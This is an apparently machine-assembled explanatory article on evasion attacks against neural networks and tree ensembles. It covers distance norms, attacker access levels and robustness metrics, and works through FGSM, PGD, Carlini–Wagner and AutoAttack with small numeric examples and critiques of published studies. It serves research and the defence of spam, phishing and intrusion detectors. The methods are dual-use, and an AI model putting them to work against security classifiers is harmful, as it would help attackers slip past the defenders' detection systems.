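# White-box and black-box evasion attacks on neural networks and tree ensembles

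## Evasion attacks, attacker access and the two kinds of model

In an evasion attack, an attacker changes an input to a trained model, causing the model to misclassify it. For example, a spammer might reword a message until it passes the filter, or an intruder might pad network traffic until a detector classifies it as ordinary browsing. The attacker does not alter the model, unlike in a poisoning attack, where the attacker tampers with the training data.

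The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces the idea of evasion attacks to a 1988 paper and to 2004 work on linear spam filters. In 2013, two groups independently introduced the method that made the field grow. They constructed evading inputs by following a model's gradient, the list of slopes that shows how fast the output rises or falls with each input feature. Most later research has been on neural networks, which have such gradients. Tree ensembles, such as random forests and XGBoost models, combine many decision trees. They have received much less attention, although companies use them widely on tabular data. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph knew of only one earlier paper on evading tree ensembles when they wrote *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2016).

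### Distance, and what each norm permits

Kantchelian and colleagues write the attacker's task as a minimisation. Given an input x, a classifier c and a distance d, find the x′ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x') \neq c(x).$$

The value of that minimum is the minimal evasion distance of x. Many experiments instead fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make, and look for any evading input within it. Such an input exists exactly when the minimal evasion distance is no larger than ε, so this distance determines whether evasion is possible for any budget. Both versions assume that a small change does not alter the true class (for example, a reworded scam is still a scam).

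The distance is nearly always a norm of the change, and the choice of norm decides what sort of attacker the resulting numbers describe.

The L0 norm counts the features that change, however large the changes are. An attacker with an L0 limit of 1 may pick any single feature and set it to any value. L∞ is the largest change to any one feature, so an attacker with an L∞ limit of ε may change every feature at once, each by up to ε. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, so the attacker may concentrate the change in one feature or spread it over many. L2 is straight-line distance. Because it squares the changes, one large change has a larger L2 norm than several small ones with the same total. A shift of 0.1 in each of 100 features has size 100 in L0, 10 in L1, 1 in L2 and 0.1 in L∞.

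The meaning of a budget also depends on the units of the features. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, attacked small networks that classify phishing pages and network traffic, with L∞ budgets of up to 0.3. They had rescaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1, so the attacker could shift every feature by up to 0.3 of its original standard deviation. On raw byte counts, a change of 0.3 would be negligible. Kantchelian and colleagues note that for features that can only be 0 or 1, L1 and L2 reduce to L0, while L∞ is uninformative because any change has size 1.

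None of these norms describes how real attackers behave or the rules that a valid input must obey. NIST recounts a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 evading pages among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images without optimising anything.

### How each kind of model computes a score

In each layer of a neural network, neurons multiply their inputs by weights, add a constant and pass the sum through a simple function. The last layer turns the results into a score for each class. Every step is continuous, so a tiny change to the input makes a tiny change to the scores. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes slopes during training, can also compute the slope of a score with respect to each input feature. An attacker can use these slopes to decide which way to change each feature. The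 popular ReLU function, which replaces negative sums with zero, creates kinks where the slope changes abruptly, but the slope exists almost everywhere else.

A decision tree is a chain of threshold tests. Each internal node compares one feature with one threshold and sends the input left or right, until the input reaches a leaf that holds a number. The ensemble adds the numbers up. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* writes the total over K trees as

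$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x),$$

and the predicted label depends on whether the total clears a cutoff, commonly zero.

The thresholds that the trees apply to a feature divide that feature's axis into intervals, and moving within an interval does not change the outcome of any test. Together, the thresholds for all features divide the input space into boxes with sides parallel to the axes. The score is constant inside each box and can change only at a wall, where it jumps. Its gradient is therefore zero inside every box and undefined at a jump, so an attacker cannot use it to choose a direction.

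Random forests and boosted ensembles differ mainly in how they are trained. A random forest grows each tree separately on a random sample of the data and averages the results. Boosting grows trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Once trained, both have the same model representation and prediction procedure, according to XGBoost's documentation. Dividing the sum of the trees' outputs by the number of trees doesn't change any boundary or label, provided the cutoff is rescaled to match.

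The steps do differ in height. In a forest of 200 trees that averages probabilities, crossing a split in one tree changes the average by at most 1/200. The forest's output can therefore look smooth at a coarse scale, although it still consists of flat steps.

The gradients in gradient boosting are slopes of the training loss with respect to the model's *output*. Johansson shows in *An intuitive explanation of gradient boosting* that for squared error they are the residuals, the gaps between predictions and targets. An attacker wants slopes with respect to the *input* instead, and for tree ensembles those are zero or undefined however the trees were trained.

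### A two-feature example

An example with two features can show all of this, with distances that readers can check by hand. The input is (0.50, 0.50). Each model flags an input when its score is above 0, and the attacker wants to change the input so that it is no longer flagged.

The tree ensemble has three trees with one split each. The first returns +1 if x1 exceeds 0.45, the second returns +1 if x2 exceeds 0.42, and the third returns +1 if x1 exceeds 0.30. Otherwise each returns −1. Their thresholds make six boxes, with these scores:

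| | x2 at most 0.42 | x2 above 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 at most 0.30 | −3 | −1 |
| x1 above 0.30 and at most 0.45 | −1 | +1 |
| x1 above 0.45 | +1 | +3 |

The input lies in the box that scores +3. Flipping one tree's vote leaves a score of +1, which still raises the flag, so the attacker has to flip two. Under L∞, the first and second trees require the smallest perturbation. Lowering x1 by 0.05 and x2 by 0.08 brings the score to −1, and the size of this perturbation is the larger change, 0.08. Any smaller perturbation leaves x2 above 0.42 and x1 above 0.30, which keeps two trees at +1.

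The best attack under L0 is different. It lowers only x1, from 0.50 to 0.30, which flips the outputs of both the first and third trees. No change to x2 alone works, because only one tree uses x2.

The network is a single neuron with the score

$$g(x) = 4(x_1 - 0.40) + 4(x_2 - 0.40).$$

At (0.50, 0.50) the score is 0.8, and the gradient is (4, 4) everywhere. Lowering both features by t lowers the score by 8t, so the input is no longer flagged once t reaches 0.10. An attacker who can change only one feature must lower it by 0.20, whichever feature it is.

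| Norm | Three trees | One neuron |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 feature (x1, by 0.20) | 1 feature (either, by 0.20) |
| L1 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| L2 | 0.094 | 0.141 |
| L∞ | 0.08 | 0.10 |

On this input, evading the trees takes a smaller change than evading the neuron in three norms and an equal change in the fourth, even though the trees' gradient gives an attacker no information. This ranking depends on the chosen numbers. If the second tree's threshold were 0.35 instead of 0.42, the trees' L∞ distance would be 0.15, larger than the neuron's. Without a useful gradient, the nearest evading input is harder to find but not necessarily farther away.

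### Four levels of access

How an attacker searches depends on what they can get from the model. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and a black-box attacker as one with little or no knowledge of the system, who may still be able to query it. It places "gray-box" attackers between the two, such as one who knows the architecture but not the parameters. For comparing networks with tree ensembles, the most useful part of white-box access is the trained model, meaning a network's weights and gradients or a tree ensemble's splits and leaf values.

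Black-box attackers have varying levels of access to the target model. In a query attack, the attacker sends inputs to the target and learns from its outputs. The attack is score-based if the attacker uses the returned probabilities or scores, and decision-based if the attacker uses only the label. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the evading input on another model, the surrogate, and then tries it on the target. Some attackers train the surrogate on the target's outputs, while others build it without querying the target.

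| What the attacker has | Against a network | Against a tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Internals (white-box) | Every weight, and so the exact gradient | Every threshold and leaf value, and so the exact boxes |
| Scores | A number that shifts with almost any change | A number that stays put inside a box and jumps at some walls |
| Labels | Which side of the boundary an input is on | The same |
| No contact | A surrogate of either kind | A surrogate of either kind |

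Suppose the attacker in the example lowers x1 to 0.45. The neuron's score falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and the trees' score falls from +3 to +1. A score-based attacker sees both scores fall and learns that the change helped. A decision-based attacker still gets "flagged" from both models and learns only that the change wasn't enough.

Comparisons most often go wrong in the top row of the table, when they treat white-box access as gradient access. An attacker who has an XGBoost model's file knows everything about the model, and can read off that 0.45 and 0.42 are the values to aim for. Kantchelian and colleagues' 2016 attack gives the splits and leaf values to an optimisation solver and uses no gradients.

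Yet a model without gradients can still face a white-box attack, which is easy to overlook. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026), a follow-up to their first paper, defines the white-box attacker as one with access to gradients. It tests two gradient methods on a network, and three query methods on a random forest and XGBoost. It reasonably omits the query attacks on the network, since an attacker with exact gradients has little use for estimates. But none of the attacks on the trees uses their thresholds, so the trees face a less informed attacker than the network does. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (2024) raises the same concern about poisoning, that black-box strategies may underestimate what an attacker can do to a tree, and adds that white-box strategies must be designed separately.

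### Measuring robustness

The common metrics all follow from the minimal evasion distance. Let dᵢ be that distance for test input i, and set it to zero if the model gets the input wrong to begin with. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of all N test inputs that the model still classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget:

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,d_i > \varepsilon\,].$$

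At ε = 0 this is ordinary accuracy. The attack success rate counts only the inputs that the model classified correctly at the start:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\varepsilon) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)}{\mathrm{RA}(0)}.$$

Robust accuracy is calculated over all inputs, while attack success rate is calculated over only those the model classifies correctly before the attack, so it matters which one a paper reports. If a model classifies 90 of 100 inputs correctly and an attacker causes the model to misclassify 45 of those 90, robust accuracy is 45% and the attack success rate is 50%.

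Comparing models at a single budget can mislead, because one may be more robust to small changes and another to large ones. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, plot robust accuracy against ε for image classifiers and find that the ranking depends heavily on ε. When they moved the L∞ budget away from the standard benchmark's value, all ten of their models for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, moved at least two places in the ranking.

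The Robustness Index, which Rajhans and Khawarey introduced in the first of their two papers, averages the whole curve up to a maximum budget:

$$\mathrm{RI} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon .$$

Here Acc(ε) is accuracy under attack. In practice one measures it at several budgets, ten in their case, and joins the points with straight lines. If Acc(ε) is the true robust accuracy, swapping the sum and the integral gives a more transparent form:

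$$\mathrm{RI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\min(d_i,\varepsilon_{\max})}{\varepsilon_{\max}}.$$

The index is thus the average evasion distance, capped at the maximum budget and expressed as a fraction of it. For the single input in the example, with an L∞ maximum of 0.20, the index is 0.40 for the trees and 0.50 for the neuron. With a maximum of 0.10, it is 0.80 for the trees and 1.00 for the neuron. Index values are therefore comparable only at the same maximum budget, as *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* warns.

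The index also mixes robustness with plain accuracy. One of the networks in that paper had an accuracy of 0.774 before any attack and an index of 0.692 under the stronger of two gradient attacks. Its low initial accuracy accounts for most of the shortfall from 1. An earlier measure, in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021), divides the area by the initial accuracy, which would turn 0.692 into 0.89. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors, uses the name "Robustness Index" for a different measure, which combines two measures of classification quality with the attack success rate and doesn't integrate over budgets.

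### What a failed attack leaves open

All of these formulas use the true minimal distance, which experimenters rarely know. Instead, they run an attack, which either finds an evading input or fails. Failure does not prove that no such input exists. Scionis and colleagues note that the distance an attack returns is an upper bound on the true one, and that high accuracy under attack may reflect a strong model or a weak attack. Measured robust accuracy and measured RI therefore tend to overstate a model's robustness, and the measured attack success rate tends to be too low.

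The three trees show how easily this happens. Suppose an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.08 tests one feature at a time. Lowering either x1 or x2 by the full 0.08 gives +1, and raising either changes nothing. All four attempts fail, even though the evading input at (0.45, 0.42) is within the budget.

The same thing happens to real models, and the effect can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* reports that an XGBoost model for detecting phishing pages had an RI of 0.98 under ZOO. ZOO estimates slopes from small changes to the input, which usually stay inside one box, where the slope is zero. Under Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores, the same model had an RI of 0.36. This is a tighter upper bound on the true value, and a better attack might lower it again.

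A search can also step over an evading region. If a tree returned −1 only for x1 between 0.44 and 0.46, an attacker who tried only 0.40 and 0.60 would not find it. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), a study of intrusion detectors, addresses this problem in its own query attack, which tries only the two ends of each feature's allowed range. Under a second search that took account of the trees' split points, the random forest still detected 99.7% of the altered attack traffic at a budget of 0.2, compared with 99.8% under the first search. This is better evidence of robustness than one failed attack, but both searches could still have missed an evading input. The paper also makes a stronger kind of claim, that its tree ensembles are robust "in an exact sense", but only against the constrained changes its threat model allows.

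Proving an exact claim requires ruling out every evading input within the budget. This is easy for the three trees, which have only six boxes. Three of the boxes have negative scores, and the nearest of these is 0.08 away in L∞. Realistic ensembles can have too many boxes to list. Ten thresholds on each of 43 features would make 11⁴³ boxes, or about 10⁴⁵, and no known method efficiently finds the nearest evading input for every ensemble.

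## Three views on whether tree ensembles are harder to evade

Researchers disagree about whether tree ensembles are harder to evade than neural networks. Some hold that they are, because a tree ensemble's output is piecewise constant and gives attackers no gradient to follow. Others hold that this blocks gradient-based search but doesn't move the nearest evading input any farther away. A third group doubts that anyone can rank the two kinds of model before specifying what the attacker knows, what resources they have and what they may change.

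### Trees are harder to evade

Zaman and Shahzad (2026), in *SHIELD-IDS*, make this case for network intrusion detectors, which flag malicious traffic. They start from an earlier system that chooses among four models: a random forest, a neural network, a logistic regression (a linear model) and a support vector machine, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. They argue that an attacker can use gradients to approximate the boundaries of all but the random forest. They add XGBoost and LightGBM, another boosted-tree library, and call such models "structurally opaque to gradient-based adversaries".

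One backward pass through a neural network gives an attacker the slope for every feature at once. An attacker who has to estimate slopes from queries, using the two-sided formula that Zaman and Shahzad give for ZOO, needs two queries per feature, or 100 queries for the 50 features that their preprocessing can leave. Those queries give the attacker a usable direction against a network, but a tree ensemble returns mostly identical answers, so the attacker learns almost nothing.

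Their other argument concerns voting. Six models vote in their system, and they reckon that an attacker must fool at least four. They write that changes tuned to a smooth model are "poorly suited to attacking tree-based decision boundaries, and vice versa". The vote counts support their argument. Among the original four models, the three smooth ones would be a majority, so a weakness they shared could decide the vote. Among six models, the smooth ones hold only three votes, so an attacker who fools all of them still has to fool a tree ensemble.

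This depends on attacks failing to transfer from smooth models to trees, but Zaman and Shahzad themselves note in their background section that inputs built with FGSM, a one-step gradient attack, transfer "with surprising frequency" to other architectures. Trees may be an exception, but their experiment could not establish this for boosted trees because it used FGSM against the network and ZOO against the random forest, and did not attack XGBoost or LightGBM. They leave attacks designed against their system to future work.

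They also attribute the smooth models' weakness to training by gradient descent, but the slope an attacker needs exists wherever the score is a smooth function of the input, however the model was trained.

### A missing gradient does not move the boundary

Kantchelian and colleagues wanted to measure the robustness of the models themselves, so they set no limit on what the attacker knows. Their measure, the minimal evasion distance, depends on where the decision boundary lies and not on how an attacker might find it, so it doesn't matter whether the model has a usable gradient. On a handwritten-digit task, their boosted trees and random forest had the shortest distances of all the models they compared, in every norm, though the network's distances were only upper bounds.

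They used this result to argue against an earlier hypothesis that networks are easy to evade because they are nearly linear over short distances. Boosted trees are extremely non-linear, yet they were even easier to evade. So local linearity may help an attacker, but a model can be easy to evade without it.

Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, also look for the smallest possible change, "to uncover the true weakness of a model". They see the flat surface as a problem only for attacks that take small steps. Their attack moves between leaves, at each step changing the leaf that one tree uses. The flatness even helps an attacker who can read the trees, because in each box only the point closest to the original input matters.

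The same argument applies to attackers who can only send queries. Rajhans and Khawarey found that XGBoost resisted ZOO but not Square Attack. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps on the phishing data did not help, which suggests that it failed because of its method rather than a shortage of queries. They conclude that testing with ZOO alone would give the false impression that XGBoost is highly robust.

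*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes neural-network defences that make standard gradient attacks fail without making the model robust. Attacks in its case study circumvented seven of nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and the paper warns against relying on methods that "only prevent gradient descent-based attacks". The parallel with tree ensembles is imperfect, since they are flat by construction and not because somebody added a defence, but in both cases a failed gradient attack is evidence only about gradient attacks.

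This view leaves out how much effort the attack takes. A minimal distance measures robustness against an attacker who always finds the best input, and such an attacker may not exist outside the experiment.

### No ranking before the attacker is specified

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) ask which attackers exist in practice. Their paper grew out of a 2022 seminar where people from industry repeatedly said that "real attackers guess". The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, and found no incident that involved gradient computations. In the study that NIST recounts, they then examined phishing pages that a security company's detector was uncertain about. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Among the rest, they found tricks attackers have known for decades.

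They also looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to evade a black-box phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker who wanted results quickly might prefer the third-place team's approach.

Deployed systems can also make queries harder for attackers to use. Facebook's spam detector, another of their cases, has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that depend on many queries. The final output draws on several layers and is delayed, so an attacker can't read off a score after each attempt.

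Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and 78 of them considered only deep learning. Three papers gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore want researchers to define the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy in relation to the whole system, and to include human labour in the cost.

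Apruzzese and colleagues do not compare trees with networks, but their argument poses a problem for both of the positions above. If real attackers don't compute gradients, a flat surface doesn't hinder them. If they don't have the model file either, they won't run Kantchelian and colleagues' solver, so a short minimal distance may not harm the defender. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since those attackers are more common. This gives Zaman and Shahzad some support, provided that trees actually stop such attackers.

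On whether real attackers compute gradients, the researchers write in their slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)." An incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported, and a successful evasion may leave no trace of how the attacker found it. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), a survey of 271 industrial practitioners, found that all the threat models it examined apply in practice, but that research often assumes more access than attackers usually have.

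*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends the argument to intrusion detection, where outsiders have no gradients, the detectors are not built to answer their queries, and traffic features constrain one another. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) partly counters this by suggesting that an attacker without gradients could run much the same search by picking candidate changes at random and keeping the best. The paper assumes this rather than testing it, and also observes that gradients are good at picking out the changes that matter. Taken together, I think the two papers suggest that a missing gradient makes the search harder by an unknown amount.

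*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about fraud detection, calling robustness "an attribute of the evaluation protocol" as well as of the model. A loan applicant can misstate their income but cannot edit a credit bureau's records, and an attack that ignores such limits can produce a record of a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard. On one dataset of online transactions, a neural network ranked first and XGBoost last when the attacker could make any change, but the order reversed once the researchers discarded invalid records.

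The ranking can also depend on the norm, even when the attacker has full knowledge of the model. When Kantchelian and colleagues retrained their boosted trees on inputs with a few altered pixels, the new model became the hardest to evade in L0 but easier to evade than the original in L1, L2 and L∞.

### A near boundary that is expensive to find

These views are largely compatible, because how far an input must move to evade a model is different from how hard that move is to find. Take an input with 20 features, all equal to 0.50, and an ensemble of two trees that flags any input with a score above 0. The first tree returns −3 if x1 is at most 0.10, and +1 otherwise. The second tests all 20 features in a chain and returns −3 if every odd-numbered feature is at most 0.45 and every even-numbered feature is above 0.55, and 0 otherwise.

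The input scores +1, so the ensemble flags it. An attacker with the model file can read the second tree's thresholds and evade the ensemble with an L∞ change barely larger than 0.05. An attacker without the file might raise or lower each feature by 0.06 at random, but only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations works. Every wrong guess also scores +1, so even a score-based attacker gets no hint.

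If the outsider instead starts from a known unflagged input, with x1 at 0.05, and moves it towards the original, the search stops at x1 = 0.10. This is 0.40 from the original, or eight times the minimal distance. The outsider will probably never find the nearest evading input, even though it is very close to the original. That may not matter to an outsider who wants to change as few features as possible, who would rather change x1 alone than all 20. But if values of x1 below 0.30 are invalid, changing x1 alone no longer works, and the outsider is left with only the nearby input that is hard to find.

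Trained ensembles are usually less extreme. They spread a decision over many trees, so a partly correct guess often shifts the score, and a score-based attacker can use that shift to improve the next guess. But black-box attacks can still do much worse than white-box ones. On a boosted model for handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues found that two decision-based attacks produced changes about 8 and 14 times as large as the smallest possible, compared with about twice as large for their own white-box attack.

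Having the model file does not guarantee that an attacker can find an evasion quickly. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that finding any input at all to which a tree ensemble gives a chosen label is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every ensemble. This is a worst-case result, and they point out that ensembles trained in practice may still be easy to evade.

### Four questions that divide the views

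One way to compare tree ensembles with neural networks is to measure the distance from an input to the nearest one that evades the model. If trained ensembles have shorter minimal distances than networks on the same data, any safety they offer comes from the difficulty of finding those evading inputs. A fair comparison requires exact distances, or equally tight bounds, for both kinds of model.

Zaman and Shahzad's argument requires that finding that input still take many queries when attackers give up on estimating slopes, but Rajhans and Khawarey's results suggest that it may not. Published query counts can also be too low. Earlier studies had announced success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks on cloud image classifiers work less well than research papers claim. It tested image services, so it doesn't show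 how many queries it takes to evade a tree ensemble.

The case for a mixed vote depends on whether attacks that fool one kind of model also fool the other, which minimal distances can't show. A network and a tree ensemble may both have a boundary close to the same input but in different directions, so that a change that fools one doesn't affect the other. Or they may rely on the same few features, so that one change could fool both.

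*FraudBench* found that the ranking reversed when invalid records were discarded after the attack had finished. This suggests that the ranking may depend on whether inputs must be valid, but Zeng and colleagues warn that such a filter measures how often an attack that ignores the validity rules happens to produce a valid record. A better test would make the attacker obey the rules throughout the search, against both kinds of model. Zeng and colleagues ran such attacks on a network and on a mixed ensemble, but not on XGBoost alone.

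## Gradient attacks on neural networks

The reliability of a robustness comparison between neural networks and tree ensembles depends on the strength of the attacks used on each. The standard white-box attacks on networks differ in how many times they compute the gradient. They also differ in whether they work within a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation or look for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification.

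### One step: FGSM

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2015, uses the gradient once. Let L(x) be the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. It is high when the model gives the true class a low score, so the attacker wants a change δ that raises it. For small changes the loss is roughly linear:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i s_i\,\delta_i,$$

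where sᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to feature i. An L∞ budget limits each feature separately, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. The best choice is to move every feature by the full ε in the direction of its slope:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x)).$$

In the linear approximation, shifting every feature by ε in the direction that increases the loss raises it by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. That sum grows with the number of features, so tiny changes to several hundred features can have a large combined effect.

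The single neuron from the earlier example flags any input with a score g above 0. At (0.50, 0.50) the score is 0.8, with a slope of 4 for each feature. With the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵍ), the slope of the loss is −1.24 for both features. FGSM uses only the signs of these slopes and lowers both features by ε. At ε = 0.05 the score is 0.4, and the neuron still flags the input. At ε = 0.10 the score reaches 0, and the input evades detection.

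The minimal L∞ distance for this input is also 0.10, so one step finds the best possible attack. This works because the neuron's score is exactly linear. The loss is curved (the linear approximation predicts 0.619 at ε = 0.10, and the true value is 0.693), but this doesn't affect the attack because FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient.

### Many steps: PGD

One bend in the score can defeat FGSM. Consider a small network with one ReLU unit, which again flags inputs that score above 0:

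$$h(x) = 2x_1 - 2x_2 + 6\max(0,\; x_1+x_2-0.93) + 0.1.$$

At (0.50, 0.50) the score is 0.52, with slopes of 8 and 4, so FGSM lowers both features by the same amount. Once their sum drops below 0.93, the ReLU unit outputs zero and the first two terms cancel. The score then stays at 0.1 however large the budget, so FGSM never evades the network, even though the input (0.44, 0.49) scores 0 and is only 0.06 from the starting point.

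Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient as it goes. Each round has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
2. Move every feature by a step size α in the direction of its slope's sign.
3. Project the result back into the budget, by returning any feature that is now more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value.

With ε = 0.10 and α = 0.05, the first step reaches (0.45, 0.45), where the score is 0.1. The slope of the score there is 2 in x1 and −2 in x2, so the second step lowers x1 and raises x2. It reaches (0.40, 0.50), which scores −0.1 and evades. A third step would take x1 to 0.35, which is 0.15 from its starting value and exceeds ε, so projection would return it to 0.40.

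PGD's success depends on its settings. Ten steps of 0.005 can't move any feature by more than 0.05, so they would fail on this input whatever the budget. Very long steps can jump back and forth over an evading region. The loss may also have several peaks within the budget, and PGD tends to climb whichever is near its starting point. Attackers therefore often run PGD from several random points within the budget, a technique known as random restarts. The attack succeeds if any run evades the model. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) is much the same but always starts from the original input.

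### The smallest change: Carlini–Wagner

Carlini and Wagner's attack, from 2017, has no budget. It searches for the nearest evading input by minimising

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot z(x+\delta),$$

where z is positive while the model is still right and zero once it is wrong. The constant c sets how much failing to evade costs relative to making a larger change.

For the neuron, z can be the score, or zero if the score is negative. Both features have the same slope, so the best attack lowers both by the same amount t, and the expression becomes 2t² + c·max(0, 0.8 − 8t). If c is below 0.05, the minimum is at t = 2c. At c = 0.02, each feature falls by only 0.04, which leaves a score of 0.48. At c = 0.05, each feature falls by 0.10 and the input evades at the minimal L2 distance, 0.141.

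The right value of c is unknown in advance and differs between inputs, so the attack has to search for it. This makes the attack slow, because it runs the whole minimisation several times, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success.

DeepFool (2016) is faster. It approximates the network as linear around the current point, moves to where the boundary would be under that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. On the neuron, it takes one step of length 0.8/√32 = 0.141.

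### A fixed set: AutoAttack

Researchers who test their own defences have little incentive to tune an attack well. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack (2020) removes most of the tuning choices by running four attacks with fixed settings, and it counts an input as robust only if all four fail on it. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that use different losses and shorten their steps when progress stalls. The third searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the fourth is Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Rajhans and Khawarey note that AutoAttack exposed inflated robustness claims across the literature.

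It still needs some adapting for detectors that only classify inputs as malicious or benign, because one of its losses compares the scores of several classes and isn't defined for two.

### Uninformative gradients and a nearby boundary

Gradient masking occurs when a network returns a useless gradient even though its boundary is close to the input. Multiplying the neuron's score by 50 causes it. The boundary doesn't move, so the minimal L∞ distance is still 0.10, but the score at (0.50, 0.50) is now 40. The neuron's probability for the true class differs from 1 by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds away. Software that computes the slope of the loss from that difference gets exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM doesn't change the input.

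An experimenter who saw only that result would call the neuron robust, but the Carlini–Wagner attack would still work if z used the raw score, whose slopes have grown to 200. Defences that round the inputs or add randomness can also mask gradients, as do some of those in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

A network that rounds each feature to the nearest 0.1 has a score made of flat steps, like a tree ensemble's. But the rest of the network is smooth, so the attacker can leave out the rounding when computing gradients, and the resulting gradients will often point in a useful direction. A tree ensemble has no smooth function underneath its steps, so PGD never moves from its starting point, and with random restarts it amounts to random guessing. Of AutoAttack's four parts, only Square Attack could make progress on a tree ensemble.

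### A step size that could not reach the budget

Properly set up, PGD should never be weaker than FGSM, since a single PGD step of size ε from the original input is FGSM. But Rajhans and Khawarey found PGD weaker on both datasets where they attacked a network. On the phishing data, the Robustness Index (RI) was 0.725 under PGD and 0.610 under FGSM.

They investigated by varying the step size, with ten steps each time and budgets of up to 0.30. These are their results on UNSW-NB15, a network-intrusion dataset, together with the farthest that ten steps could move a feature:

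| Attack | Farthest possible move | RI |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, step 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, step 0.01 (default) | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, step 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| FGSM | the full budget | 0.713 |
| PGD, step 0.05 | 0.50, cut to the budget | 0.679 |
| PGD, step 0.10 | 1.00, cut to the budget | 0.674 |

Rajhans and Khawarey argue that projection holds PGD back at small budgets. They say that at a budget of 0.033, ten steps of 0.01 overshoot the limit and projection cuts them back, so PGD never gets as far as FGSM. At a budget of 0.30, they write, ten such steps add up to the full budget.

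This explanation is backwards. The default PGD takes ten steps of 0.01, which add up to 0.10. At a budget of 0.033, a feature that keeps moving in one direction reaches the limit on the fourth step, and projection holds it there. At a budget of 0.30, it gets only a third of the way. Six of the ten tested budgets are above 0.10, and at all six the default PGD searches a smaller region than FGSM can reach. This fits the results, in which PGD loses to FGSM at the three step sizes that can't cover 0.30 and beats it at the two that can.

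The same arithmetic applies to any data, although they also describe the effect as specific to tabular data with standardised features. Their remedy, a step of ε divided by the number of steps, lets a feature reach the limit under PGD only if it moves in the same direction at every step. A longer step is safer. At the largest budget, their strongest attack used a step more than three times as long as this rule would give.

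The network's index was 0.087 higher under the default setting than under the strongest PGD attack tested. This result comes from a single run on one network, but using a weak attack is an easy mistake, and it always makes the network look more robust than it is. If PGD is weaker than FGSM, the PGD attack is faulty and its result should not be used in a comparison with tree ensembles.

Accuracy that rises under attack is another warning sign. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), a lending model trained on FGSM inputs had an accuracy of 0.848 on clean data and 0.880 under FGSM. An attacker can always leave an input unchanged, so a competent attack can't raise accuracy. FGSM uses the true label to choose the direction of its change, so the model may have learned to infer the label from that change. Before that training, FGSM and PGD each lowered accuracy from 0.815 to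 0.800, while salt-and-pepper noise, which pushes random features to extreme values, lowered it to 0.786. Unless the noise made larger changes, the gradient attacks missed some inputs that would have evaded the model.

### Five attacks on eleven tabular datasets

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of these methods on tabular data. It tests FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool against a logistic regression, a plain network and two transformers, TabTransformer and FTTransformer, which use attention to weigh features against one another. The benchmark includes no tree ensembles. Its budgets also mean something different from those of Rajhans and Khawarey because it scales numerical features to between 0 and 1, so an ε of 0.3 is 30% of a feature's range.

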